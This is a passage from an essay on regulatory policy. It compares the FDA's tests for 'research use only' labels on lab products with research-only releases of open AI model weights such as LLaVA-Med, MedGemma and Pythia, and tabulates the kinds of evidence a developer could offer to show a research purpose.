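The label raises much the same problem as a research licence for weights. A laboratory can use the same bottle of a chemical to study a gene and to test a patient. Inspecting the chemical doesn't show which use it is for, and the manufacturer earns the same either way.

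Under the FDA's 2013 guidance, labeling a product "research use only" doesn't exempt it if other evidence shows that the manufacturer intends it for diagnosis. The agency considers all the circumstances of distribution, including how and to whom the company markets the product.

A manufacturer can contradict its own label by advertising how accurately the product detects a disease, telling clinical laboratories that they can validate the product themselves and then offer it as a test for patients, or seeking business from laboratories that only do diagnostic work. The FDA also considers technical support. Helping a customer repair an instrument is consistent with research, but helping it validate a test for patients suggests that the manufacturer knows what the customer is doing and supports it.

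The FDA had used similar reasoning before it issued the guidance. In June 2010 it wrote to Illumina, which makes equipment for reading DNA. Illumina had labelled some of its products for research only, but the FDA objected that the company was knowingly supplying them to firms that sold genetic tests to the public.

In draft guidance from 2011, the FDA proposed that a company should stop selling a research product to a laboratory once it learned that the laboratory was using it for diagnosis. Manufacturers and laboratories objected, partly because many laboratories make their own patient tests from such products. The final guidance dropped that proposal, but a company's knowledge can still be part of the evidence of what its product is for.

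This is a sensible compromise for physical goods. A hospital laboratory may do both research and diagnosis, so a sale to one proves little by itself. A pattern of sales visits, support requests and repeat orders is much more informative, and it builds up whether or not the manufacturer wants it to. The FDA can also inspect the company's records and act before the next delivery.

### A research label on a medical model

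In 2023 Microsoft published LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images. Its developers trained it on figures and captions from biomedical papers. Microsoft released the weights under terms close to a research-use-only label. It allowed their use for research and for reproducing the results in its paper, excluded use in clinical care, and described any deployed use, commercial or not, as outside the model's scope.

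An official could test Microsoft's statement with the FDA's questions. The company presented the model in a research paper, without a price or a sales campaign, which fits the label. The question about customers is less useful because Microsoft didn't choose who downloaded the weights and sent no sales staff to hospitals, so there are no invoices or visit reports to examine.

Some evidence about support may remain, because developers often answer users' questions in public on GitHub. Explaining how to load the file would be neutral. If the developers helped a hospital measure the model's accuracy on its own patients before the hospital used it for diagnosis, that would look like the support the FDA objects to.

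On these facts the research label is believable, but it describes only Microsoft's purpose. If a start-up turns the weights into a product that reads X-rays for doctors, the FDA can examine the start-up's advertising and customers. But if a doctor runs the model privately on a hospital computer, there may be neither to examine.

Google's MedGemma, a family of open-weight medical models from 2025, comes with a similar-sounding warning that the models' outputs aren't meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment, and that developers must validate and adapt the models for their own use. But Google also presents MedGemma as a starting point for building healthcare applications, and its terms permit commercial use. The warning means that the models aren't ready for patients, but Google doesn't claim that they are only for research.

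The material surrounding the two warnings shows that Microsoft wanted other scientists to study its model, while Google wanted companies to build products with MedGemma. An inspector who compared only the warnings could easily miss this difference.

### What a developer could offer as evidence

A developer that wants to show a research purpose could draw on ten kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Who can check it | How easily a developer without a research purpose could produce it |
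|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Anyone can read it, but nobody can verify it directly | Very easily, since it takes one sentence |
| Licence terms | Anyone | Easily, though a research-only licence turns away paying users |
| Marketing | Anyone, for public material; a regulator with powers to demand documents, for private sales pitches | With some difficulty, because it would have to avoid promoting commercial uses everywhere |
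| Funding and governance | Funders, auditors and regulators; the public sees only what the developer discloses | Fairly easily on paper, by setting up a non-profit; real independence is harder |
| Ethics approval | The committee that gave it | With difficulty, although approval of a small study may not cover the release |
| Study protocol | A registry can confirm its date, and specialists can judge its quality | Easily after the event; with difficulty if it predates training and matches the later work |
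| Choice of recipients | A regulator with the access log, and the recipients themselves | With difficulty, if recipients confirm real projects; a public download provides no such evidence |
| Design choices | Specialists with the weights, code and training records | With difficulty, if the choices help researchers but make a worse product |
| Outside audit | The auditor, and anyone who can see the full report | Easily with a friendly auditor and a narrow brief; otherwise with difficulty |
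| Conduct after learning of misuse | Users, journalists, websites that host the model and regulators | With difficulty, because a proper response usually costs something |

A declaration is useful mainly as evidence against a developer that later contradicts it. If a company signs a statement that it has no commercial plans and a regulator then finds a price list, the statement helps show that the company was dishonest. Licence terms can also count against a developer, because a company that sells commercial permission to anyone who asks will find it hard to claim that research was its only aim.

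The Hamburg courts were right that a company can pay for genuine research. It is useful to ask whether the funder could choose the project, delay publication or see the results first, which the contract should show. A regulator can demand the contract, but a photographer suing a non-profit may never see it.

University ethics committees mainly protect the people who take part in a study, for example by checking that patients agreed to the use of their scans. A committee can approve a study without considering what strangers might do with the published weights. Many projects that train models on public text never go before a committee, so an official shouldn't treat a lack of approval as suspicious.

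A study protocol is better evidence of a research purpose if the developer registered it before training began, because the date shows that the research question came first. Officials can also compare the plan with what the developer trained, measured and published. A protocol written after a regulator's first letter would be almost worthless, since a language model could draft one in minutes.

Design choices can be strong evidence of a release's purpose because they cost money and leave a record. EleutherAI's Pythia project published 154 versions of each of its models, saved at different stages of training, so that researchers could study how the models learned. A customer who wants a chatbot has little use for the unfinished versions. A model refined for customer service and made to run efficiently on phones looks more like a product, although researchers can study it too. Safety filtering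 is more ambiguous, because a company may remove dangerous material just to protect its reputation.

The value of an audit depends on what the auditor can see. The model card alone confirms very little, but an auditor with access to internal emails, budgets and product plans can check whether staff described the project to one another as research. Developers have good reasons to keep such documents from the public, so they could let an independent auditor read them and publish a conclusion. A regulator should ask who chose and paid the auditor, and what the developer held back.

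Several of these items can come from a single decision, as when a company lawyer writes a declaration, a licence and a cautious paragraph for the model card in one afternoon. All three contain the same claim, so an official should count them roughly as one piece of evidence. A dated protocol, a funder's confirmation and published results come from different people at different times, and it is much harder to arrange for them all to agree.

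Small developers are at a disadvantage in showing what a release was for, because a doctoral student may have no auditor, funder or ethics committee, while a large company can afford all three. Officials should therefore give more weight to evidence that a real researcher can easily produce, such as a dated plan, working notes and the code for the experiments. A company with no interest in the research would have to fabricate the whole project to produce the same evidence.

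A developer can't qualify for an exemption in advance by pointing to how it acted after learning of misuse, because that happens after release. But its later conduct can support or undermine its earlier claim about what the release was for. Microsoft's removal of the VibeVoice code is decent evidence of what the company wanted, because the removal did some harm to its reputation and to researchers who wanted the tool. If a company had learned of the same misuse and begun to advertise the model's popularity, a regulator would have had good reason to doubt its original description.
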